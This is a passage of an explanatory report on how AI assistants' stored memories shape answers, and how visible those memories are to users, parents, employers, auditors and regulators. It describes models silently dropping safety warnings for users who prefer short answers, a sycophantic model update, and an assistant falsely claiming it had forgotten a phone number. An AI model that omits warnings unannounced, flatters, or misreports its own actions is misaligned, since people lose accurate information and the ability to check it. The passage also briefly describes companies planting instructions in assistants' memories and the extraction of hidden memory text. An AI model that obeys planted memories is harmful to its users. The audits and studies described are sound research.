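A missing warning is even harder to notice than a change of sources. Cahyono (2026), in *Remembered as Brief*, gave five inexpensive models questions about 100 everyday decisions, each with a list of facts that the user needed to know. Adding the memory "Prefers short, simple answers" made every model leave out such facts more often. The share of answers missing at least one fact rose from 16% to 64% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and from 4% to 12% for GPT-6 Luna. Depending on the model, 78% to 96% of the incomplete answers gave no sign that anything was missing.

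In one case, a user with an attached garage asked where to put a generator to keep it out of the rain. Without the preference, Gemini first warned the user never to run it indoors or in the garage, and explained that it produces deadly carbon monoxide. With the preference, it suggested a covered porch at least 20 feet from the house and did not mention carbon monoxide.

Users who ask for short answers should expect less detail, and Cahyono found that length explained most of the effect. The omissions also may not lead to worse decisions. When GPT-6 Luna played the user and made a plan from each answer, the share of harmful or uninformed plans stayed between 20% and 23%. A human reader might know less than the model and be misled more often, but nobody tested this. Language models wrote and checked the questions, and the only human reviewer was not an expert in the subjects.

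A product can tell users about such omissions without showing them the whole profile. When Cahyono instructed the models to include essential information and say when they had left details out, unannounced omissions fell to between 2% and 8% of answers. Much of the omitted content was still absent, but users knew to ask for more.

### What users, parents and employers can check

Users who can't see that a stored note caused a poor answer may blame the model or rephrase the question, and neither removes the note. The memory page may not help. Jarin and colleagues found that such pages leave out much of what assistants can recall. Stored memories that can't be read are also harder to check for entries that are wrong or that someone else has planted. Jain and colleagues suggest pinning the user's profile to the top of the chat and marking which memories shaped each answer.

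Parents and employers see even less than users do, since a setting shows them whether memory is on but not how it changes answers. Suppose a child mentions being hopeless with numbers while asking for help with something else. In Cahyono's experiment, the models saved a similar remark from an unrelated chat in 78% to 100% of cases. A parent who checked the settings would not learn how that note affected homework help. It may have had little effect, because when Cahyono compared the same chat with and without the remark, the remark clearly made later answers less complete in only one of the five models.

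An employer has a similar problem if two employees ask which supplier to use and get different recommendations under identical settings. Letting a parent or manager read the profile would solve this but expose things the user told the assistant in confidence. It would be better to let parents and managers test the product with sample profiles and see how the answers change.

### Why researchers and regulators miss it

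Researchers usually test a model by sending it one question at a time with no memory. Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025), in *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, compared this method with answers from people's own accounts. They asked 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users to paste in the same 13 prompts and return the answers. When the prompt asked for company recommendations, Tesla appeared in 93% of the tests without memory but only 35% of answers from real accounts.

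Memory may not account for the whole difference, because the blank tests went through the interface for software developers, while the users' apps may have added their own instructions or tools. The study still shows that blank tests can be a poor guide to what users receive. Wang and colleagues point out that an educational model could pass such a test as safe for children, then develop problems as it accumulates memories of them.

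The blank tests persist partly because of cost. In *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable*, Zewe quotes Jain as saying that evaluations involving people are expensive but can reveal things other tests miss.

Regulators can demand documents that researchers can't get, but they still depend on what the company chose to measure and record. Before OpenAI's April 2025 update, its standard tests looked good and a small trial suggested that users liked the new model, though some expert testers felt that something was slightly off. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, so it released the update. It later admitted that its release notes had said too little about the changes. A regulator who had asked for the test results at the time would have received mostly favorable ones. To examine the effects of memory, a regulator would need to require tests with realistic profiles as well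 as ask for existing results.

### Invented users and donated data

Audits with invented users let researchers change one fact about a user and keep the rest the same. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) explains that researchers can't do this with real people. Studies of real people are also hard to run at scale.

*Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (Karadal and Keküllüoğlu, 2025) used this approach on ChatGPT itself. Karadal and Keküllüoğlu gave one account memories of typically Republican views on guns, abortion, vaccination and diversity programs, gave another the opposite views, and kept a third blank. The news stories ChatGPT listed did not differ systematically between the accounts. But when asked how to improve America, it recommended local businesses and shared American values to the account with Republican views, and diversity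 programs and affordable college to the account with the opposite views. For most questions, Karadal and Keküllüoğlu compared only one answer per account, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

The researchers had difficulty getting ChatGPT to remember the views. It saved nothing after they had repeated their statements up to ten times, so they began discussing the subjects with it. The "Republican" argued against diversity programs for 20 messages, while ChatGPT replied with counterarguments, and finally had to tell it directly to remember. An account built this way may not resemble a real conservative's. *MemAudit* (2026), which also tests memory with invented users, warns that such users don't represent all real behavior, particularly that of people who are very private, use several languages or change quickly.

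The donated memories that Dash and colleagues collected are realistic because they came from people's own use of ChatGPT. But a donated history contains only the answers the person received, so researchers can't tell from it what ChatGPT would have answered without a particular memory. They also can't study memories that the company leaves out of the export.

Researchers can combine the two methods by giving a donated profile to a copy of the assistant and then removing one memory at a time. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (2025) says that testing a copy is worthwhile only if auditors know which model the product uses and have access to it, and that they should check that the copy behaves like the original. Memory makes this harder because, as Jain and colleagues note, companies don't offer their products' memory features through the developer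 interface. An auditor can use the same model but has to guess how the product selects memories and what instructions it adds.

An easier improvement would be to ask volunteers to put each question to their own assistant several times, with half the attempts in temporary chats. This would measure how memory affects answers in the actual product, but it wouldn't identify which memory was responsible. To find that out, auditors need a record of what the product put into the context window. Wang and colleagues ask companies to explain how personalization works and to give researchers anonymized user profiles or realistic artificial ones. With both the profiles and the record, outsiders could repeat Hagar's experiment on the products people use.

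## Technical and practical reasons for showing less, and pressures to show more

A company may have reasons unrelated to revenue for showing users only a summary, or for refusing auditors a record of what its product puts into the context window. Some of these reasons are good. Comparing the product with others, sometimes from the same company, helps to show how far these reasons explain the company's choice.

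### A profile that keeps changing

Saved memories are easier to list than a synthesized profile because each one is a separate line. If a user mentions a bad knee in January, asks about swimming pools in March and complains about stairs in May, the background process may write "prefers low-impact exercise" and reword it after the next chat. No conversation contains that phrase, so the product can't simply link it to a source. If the user deletes the January chat, it is unclear whether the phrase should be deleted too.

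In *Can an AI Assistant Really Forget?*, Ramesh (2026) studied a version of this problem in Google's open model Gemma 3. Ramesh recorded which of the model's stored internal values belonged to each exchange, so that a deletion request could exclude exactly those. The edited model revealed fewer deleted answers than one that was only told to forget. But an attack could still distinguish the edited memory from one that had never held the exchange, probably because the exchange had already influenced what the model stored afterwards. Ramesh worked with internal values rather than written notes, so the experiment illustrates the difficulty but does not measure it in ChatGPT.

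A company can get around this by writing a new profile from the remaining chats. Anthropic's older memory worked roughly this way, updating its summary within 24 hours when a user deleted a conversation. Doing this for years of chats from hundreds of millions of people would cost far more, and OpenAI had to cut its computing costs before it could offer dreaming to free users.

It is also hard to trace how one note influenced an answer. A product could regenerate the answer without the note and compare the two. Because answers vary by chance, it might do this ten times for each note, which for 100 notes means 1,000 extra answers for every reply. The method would still miss some influences. If two notes both say the user is vegetarian, removing just one changes nothing. OpenAI's warning that its list of sources may be incomplete is therefore reasonable.

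These difficulties explain why an assistant can't reliably tell a user which note produced a sentence, and perhaps why some information survives deletion, but not why users can't read the current profile. With each reply, the product could save a copy of the text it gave the model. OpenAI instead offers a page where users can "quickly glean the highlights", and suggests that anyone who wants more detail "just chat with the model". In the audit by Jarin and colleagues, ChatGPT's answer to a general question was less complete than its memory page.

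Designers can also make memory traceable from the start. *REMORA* (2026) describes a voice assistant that helps people recall their own conversations and withholds any answer it can't support with evidence. The rule is there because users can check most of a chatbot's made-up claims against outside sources, but can check one about their own past only against the memory they needed help with. The rule would be harder to apply to ChatGPT, because it is easier to document a lookup of what someone said than the way memory changed a dinner suggestion.

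### How much detail helps

Companies can also argue that a complete profile would confuse people or make them trust the product less. The best-known evidence comes from an online course where students graded one another's essays and an algorithm corrected the grades for harsh, generous or inaccurate graders. In *How Much Information?* (2016), Kizilcec randomly gave 103 students one of three explanations with their grade and asked how well they understood the process and how fair and accurate it seemed. The answers formed a trust score from 0 to 6.

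| What students saw | Average trust when the grade was lower than expected | Average trust when it was about as expected |
|---|---|---|
| The grade, with one sentence saying it came from their peers | 3.02 | 4.18 |
| The grade and an account of how the algorithm corrects for bias | 3.72 | 3.70 |
| The same account, plus each peer's original grade and the adjustments | 2.77 | 3.89 |

Disappointed students who saw only their grade trusted the system much less than satisfied students did. Explaining the algorithm removed this difference, but also showing the individual grades brought it back. Kizilcec suggests that the extra figures either confused students or drew their attention back to a result they disliked. Among students who got roughly the grade they expected, the explanation made no clear difference to trust.

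The experiment was small, averaging about 17 students in each of the six groups, and did not measure what the students did afterwards. The middle explanation also presented the algorithm as a way to make grading fairer, so its tone may have helped as much as its content.

Someone who opens a memory page after a strange answer is in a similar position to the disappointed students. A short account of how the assistant builds its profile might reassure them, while a full list of its guesses might not, as Parakhin's team found. Lower trust is not always bad for the user, though, because a student who finds out that the graders disagreed widely has learned something true about the grade. A company that leaves out such details to preserve trust protects its own reputation as well as the user's peace of mind, so the usability explanation is hard to separate from the commercial one.

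Kizilcec's own advice was to match the explanation to the situation and consider letting people who want to find out more do so. For memory, that would mean a short summary with the full text one click away, which would also suit users who prefer not to know. The result does not support withholding the full text from people who ask for it. ITIF, which defends personalization, sets a lower standard. It wants consumers to be able to view "significant data practices", which a good summary might satisfy.

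Other studies found that showing users more can help. *VizCopilot* (2025) describes a workplace chatbot that displays the context it has retrieved and lets users change it, and reports that they felt more confident and in control. Xu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *What should AI forget?*, cite a pilot study in which memory lowered people's opinion of a chatbot when the memory was hidden and raised it when the memory was visible.

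### Safety and secrecy

Other people may see a user's screen, and a memory page collects in one place details that would otherwise be scattered over hundreds of chats. This is a good reason to leave some subjects off the page, and it would explain why ChatGPT's page omitted drug use. But anyone holding the phone could also ask the assistant, which disclosed the drug use when the testers asked. Requiring a password to open the page, or not storing the information, would protect the user better.

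OpenAI's use of context for safety, which continues even when memory is off, may also require some secrecy. A company might not want someone planning violence to see which remarks caused alarm. That could justify hiding a small record, but it can't explain why everyday facts are missing, since OpenAI describes these safety uses as separate from personalization.

Safety is also a reason to show more. According to Columbia Journalism Review, Microsoft's researchers reported in February 2026 that 31 companies had tried to plant instructions in assistants' memories. The companies hid the instructions behind "Summarize with AI" buttons, and some told the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. A user can't remove a planted memory that the assistant's memory page doesn't list. *Episodic memory in AI agents poses new safety risks* proposes that people should be able to interpret an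 agent's memories, and that users, but not the agent, should be able to add or delete them.

Trade secrecy is a familiar defense in disputes over credit scores, and an AI company could use it for memory too. A rival that collected thousands of complete profiles, along with the chats behind them, might train its own system to choose and word memories in the same way. But each user would see only one profile, and the company could show what it had stored without explaining its method. In 2025, Willison and Rehberger got ChatGPT's memory text with a few prompts, so the format was hardly secret. OpenAI did not mention trade secrets when it announced dreaming.

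### Memory files in coding agents

Coding agents, which write and edit software, show that automatic memory can be readable. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, users write standing instructions in files named CLAUDE.md, which Anthropic describes as plain text that Claude reads at the start of every session. Claude also writes its own notes, for example when a user corrects it.

*Claude Code Memory*, an online guide, describes these notes as text files in a folder on the user's computer. At the start of a session, the agent loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of a main file, and it opens topic files as needed. Users can edit or delete any of the files, so they can see what the agent has stored and much of what it reads, which ChatGPT's summary does not show them. But the files don't reveal which line affected a piece of code.

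OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, also keeps memory in text files. On the day OpenAI announced its new dreaming system, the developer Manton Reece contrasted it with Codex and OpenClaw, whose files, he said, make their memory "fairly transparent". OpenAI shows the notes in one product and a summary in another, which makes it harder to argue that notes written by a model can't be shown.

Codex shows more than ChatGPT, possibly because its business isn't built on long, intimate conversations, but other differences between the products could also explain this. Programmers are used to reading text files, and Codex already works in folders on their computers. Its notes are mostly about a project, so reading them is unlikely to hurt anyone's feelings. A wrong note can also break a program, which gives customers a practical reason to check.

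One of these differences doesn't apply to OpenClaw, which handles personal tasks such as email and calendars. *Memory as cookies?* (Zhang and Zhu, 2026) uses it as an example of memory on the user's own device, where the agent remembers what it writes to disk. This means personal memory can be readable too. Where the memory is kept may matter more than its subject, since users can read files on their own computers unless the company hides them, but can see memory on the company's servers only if it builds a way to show them.

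### Workplace accounts

OpenAI turns its improved memory off by default for healthcare customers and regulated workspaces, whose agreements on health data do not cover the feature. American health privacy law requires such an agreement before a company handles patient records for a hospital. Administrators can allow the feature, but OpenAI tells them not to enter patient data when they use it. Anthropic does not offer memory at all to organizations with health-privacy or public-sector agreements.

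The contract is a simpler explanation for this than companies choosing to switch off hidden memory for customers who would object to it. Hospitals differ from ordinary users in their legal duties, bargaining power and the data they hold, as well as in how they pay.

Companies have generally offered memory to business customers too. MacRumors' *Anthropic Brings Automatic Memory to Claude Pro and Max Users* (2025) reports that Anthropic gave automatic memory to Team and Enterprise customers in August 2025, two months before individual subscribers got it. Businesses also get more control over it. According to OpenAI's *Memory FAQ (Business Version)*, the owner of a ChatGPT Business workspace can turn memory off for everyone, which deletes members' saved memories, and OpenAI does not train its models on the workspace's data by default.

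Employees do not always gain privacy when their employer gets more control. Anthropic tells owners that they can't view a member's individual memories, but says on the same help page that administrators can export all memory.

OpenAI released its memory summary first to Plus and Pro subscribers, who see no ads, and its warning that the summary leaves things out also applies to plans without ads. Advertising therefore can't be the direct reason for gaps in those subscribers' summaries, although OpenAI may have designed one page for everyone with its free users in mind. A researcher could test this by giving the same invented history to a free account, a Plus account and a Business account. If the three summaries omitted the same facts, the cause would probably not be how OpenAI makes money from each account.

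### Claude's old summary and ChatGPT's new one

Until the summer of 2026, Claude kept a running summary that a background process repeatedly rewrote, much like the profile that dreaming writes. Anthropic told users that the summary's page "displays everything Claude remembers about you", whereas OpenAI tells users that its summary does not show everything. So constant rewriting does not by itself prevent a company from promising to show the whole text.

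Claude's memory was easier to show in full, however, because there was less of it. Claude's summary focused on work, while ChatGPT can also draw on files and email, and in the audit Claude remembered far less. Claude still recalled a few facts that were not on its page, so either the promise was not quite accurate or Claude sometimes guessed correctly.

The two companies also earn money differently, so this comparison can't separate the technical explanation from the commercial one.

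### Rivals, customers and critics

Anthropic uses readable memory as a selling point. Çelebi (2025) reports in *Anthropic gives Claude a real memory and lets users edit it directly* that the company called Claude's memory "fully transparent" when it extended the feature to all paying subscribers in October 2025. Anthropic made a similar pitch when it announced the topic list in August 2026. The company evidently expects openness to attract customers, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that hiding memory is always profitable.

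The August update also made Claude save topics during a chat instead of summarizing it afterwards. The Next Web's *Anthropic merges Claude chat and Cowork memory, on by default* points out that this removes the pause in which a user might have decided a conversation was not worth keeping. Although users can read more of what Claude stores, they have less time to prevent it from storing something.

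Moving memory between assistants creates a different pressure. Claude can import memories from other assistants and export its own, although Anthropic calls this feature experimental. Anthropic also includes all memory in its data exports, which OpenAI apparently no longer does. A smaller company can gain more from imports than it loses from exports, because most of the customers it wants already use a rival. It is unclear whether Anthropic would make memory as easy to move if Claude had the most users.

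Stanford HAI's workshop report proposes that users, rather than companies, control a store of readable memory entries, each marked with its date, source and degree of confidence. An assistant would receive only the entries it needed for a task, and a permanent log would record which service had read which entries. Users could see from the log when an assistant had consulted their memory, which no memory page now shows fully, but not what a company did with an entry after reading it.

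Some business customers want readable memory because their work depends on exact wording. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *Memory Summary Cannot Replace Saved Memories for Power Users and Business Workspaces*, a user requested pinned memories, a history of changes, and import and export tools. *Memory Summary should not replace Saved Memories* argues that a summary can't preserve a firm's writing standards or operating procedures. A few forum posts don't show how many customers agree. OpenAI lets some users go back to the saved list, but it has not linked this option to the complaints.

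Press criticism often came before changes, but the dates alone don't show that it caused them.

| Date | Criticism | Change |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Willison and Rehberger publish the hidden parts of ChatGPT's memory | |
| July 2025 | Bogen finds that deletion settings behave unpredictably | |
| August 2025 | | OpenAI adds memory confined to one project |
| October 2025 | | Anthropic gives individual subscribers a memory they can read and edit |
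| April 2026 | Columbia Journalism Review surveys the risks of memory | |
| June 2026 | Caswell reports that ChatGPT's new summary is incomplete | OpenAI introduces the summary |
| August 2026 | | Anthropic lists Claude's memories by topic |
| November 2026 | Jarin and colleagues publish their audit | |

OpenAI introduced its summary 13 months after Willison and Rehberger's posts and two months after the article in Columbia Journalism Review. Two months is a short time to design such a page, and OpenAI needed a new page anyway because dreaming had replaced the list. OpenAI had already begun showing the sources behind some answers when it released GPT-5.5, according to Engadget's *ChatGPT's memory is getting better, especially if you're on the free tier*. Legal pressure was also growing at the time. The published audit appeared almost three months after Anthropic's list of topics, so the list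 can't have been a response to it.

The clearest case of a company responding to pressure is a small one, the "Memory updated" notice from 2024. OpenAI publicly attributed the notice to feedback, and the pressure came from users.

### Designs for readable memory

Researchers have been designing more open kinds of memory since at least 2023. *Memory Sandbox* (Huang, Kamana and Gutierrez, 2023) turned each piece of a conversation into an object on the screen. Users could edit an object, delete it, drag it into another chat or hide it from the model for a while. They could also have the model condense several objects into one, then click on the summary to see the original text. The screen showed users what the model received.

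Huang and colleagues left user testing for future work, and their system handled only a few conversations. Arranging years of memories by hand would soon become tiresome. *Memolet* describes a related tool that lets people choose which past conversations an assistant should reuse and how. A user study found the tool useful, but it too depends on people being willing to make those choices.

The Center for Democracy & Technology has published a report by Joshi and Bogen on how AI systems remember and act on personal data. According to George Washington University's notice of a seminar on the report, they argue that decisions made now will determine whether memory strengthens users' control or entrenches privacy problems. In a separate article, Joshi and Bogen criticize most agents for putting everything about a user into one unstructured store. A company that mixes health notes with work notes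 in this way will find it hard to show them separately or apply different rules to them.

Xu and colleagues asked what an assistant should not remember at all. They collected 179 incidents from 146 people who had told an assistant something and later wanted it to forget. The incidents fell into 15 categories, including some familiar from privacy law, such as health and finances, and others that are not, such as loneliness, low self-esteem and conflicts with acquaintances. Context also mattered, since people might be happy for an assistant to remember that they work in technology, but not that they are looking for another job while still employed.

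The researchers then built FENCE, a program that keeps conversations in chosen categories out of memory. All 15 categories are on by default, and users can turn any off. When someone writes about a breakup, for instance, FENCE shows which categories it detected and removes the conversation from the chat list after 24 hours. The user can choose to keep the conversation, with or without adding it to memory.

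Fifteen people tried FENCE and a conventional memory system in a one-hour session, using a situation based on their own experience. Twelve found it easier to understand how FENCE's memory behaved. With FENCE, the median score for understanding rose from 3.5 to 4.5 and the median score for trust rose from 3 to 4. Mental effort did not fall significantly. These were first impressions of a prototype, and participants may have guessed which version the researchers had built.

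FENCE also makes mistakes. Its language model missed about 18% of the category labels that three researchers chose by majority vote, and they had rejected about a third of the labels it applied. One participant pointed out that FENCE might block a traumatic story about a fictional character, which a novelist would want the assistant to remember. One sensitive remark can also keep months of unrelated conversation out of memory.

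Only three of the 15 participants found the conventional system's memory page without help, although the researchers had told them to imagine that they didn't want the information kept. Seven asked the assistant to forget it or stop keeping it. If real products are similar, a company might decide for purely practical reasons that a complete page is not worth building, because few people would open it. But a page that few people open would also drive few people away, which weakens the commercial case for hiding anything.

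One participant asked the conventional system to forget a phone number, then tested it by asking for the number. The assistant replied that it did not remember, but the number was still visible in the chat, and the participant said, "I don't believe it." Xu and colleagues conclude that proof of forgetting should come from a record the system keeps, because a model's account of what it has done may be plausible but wrong.
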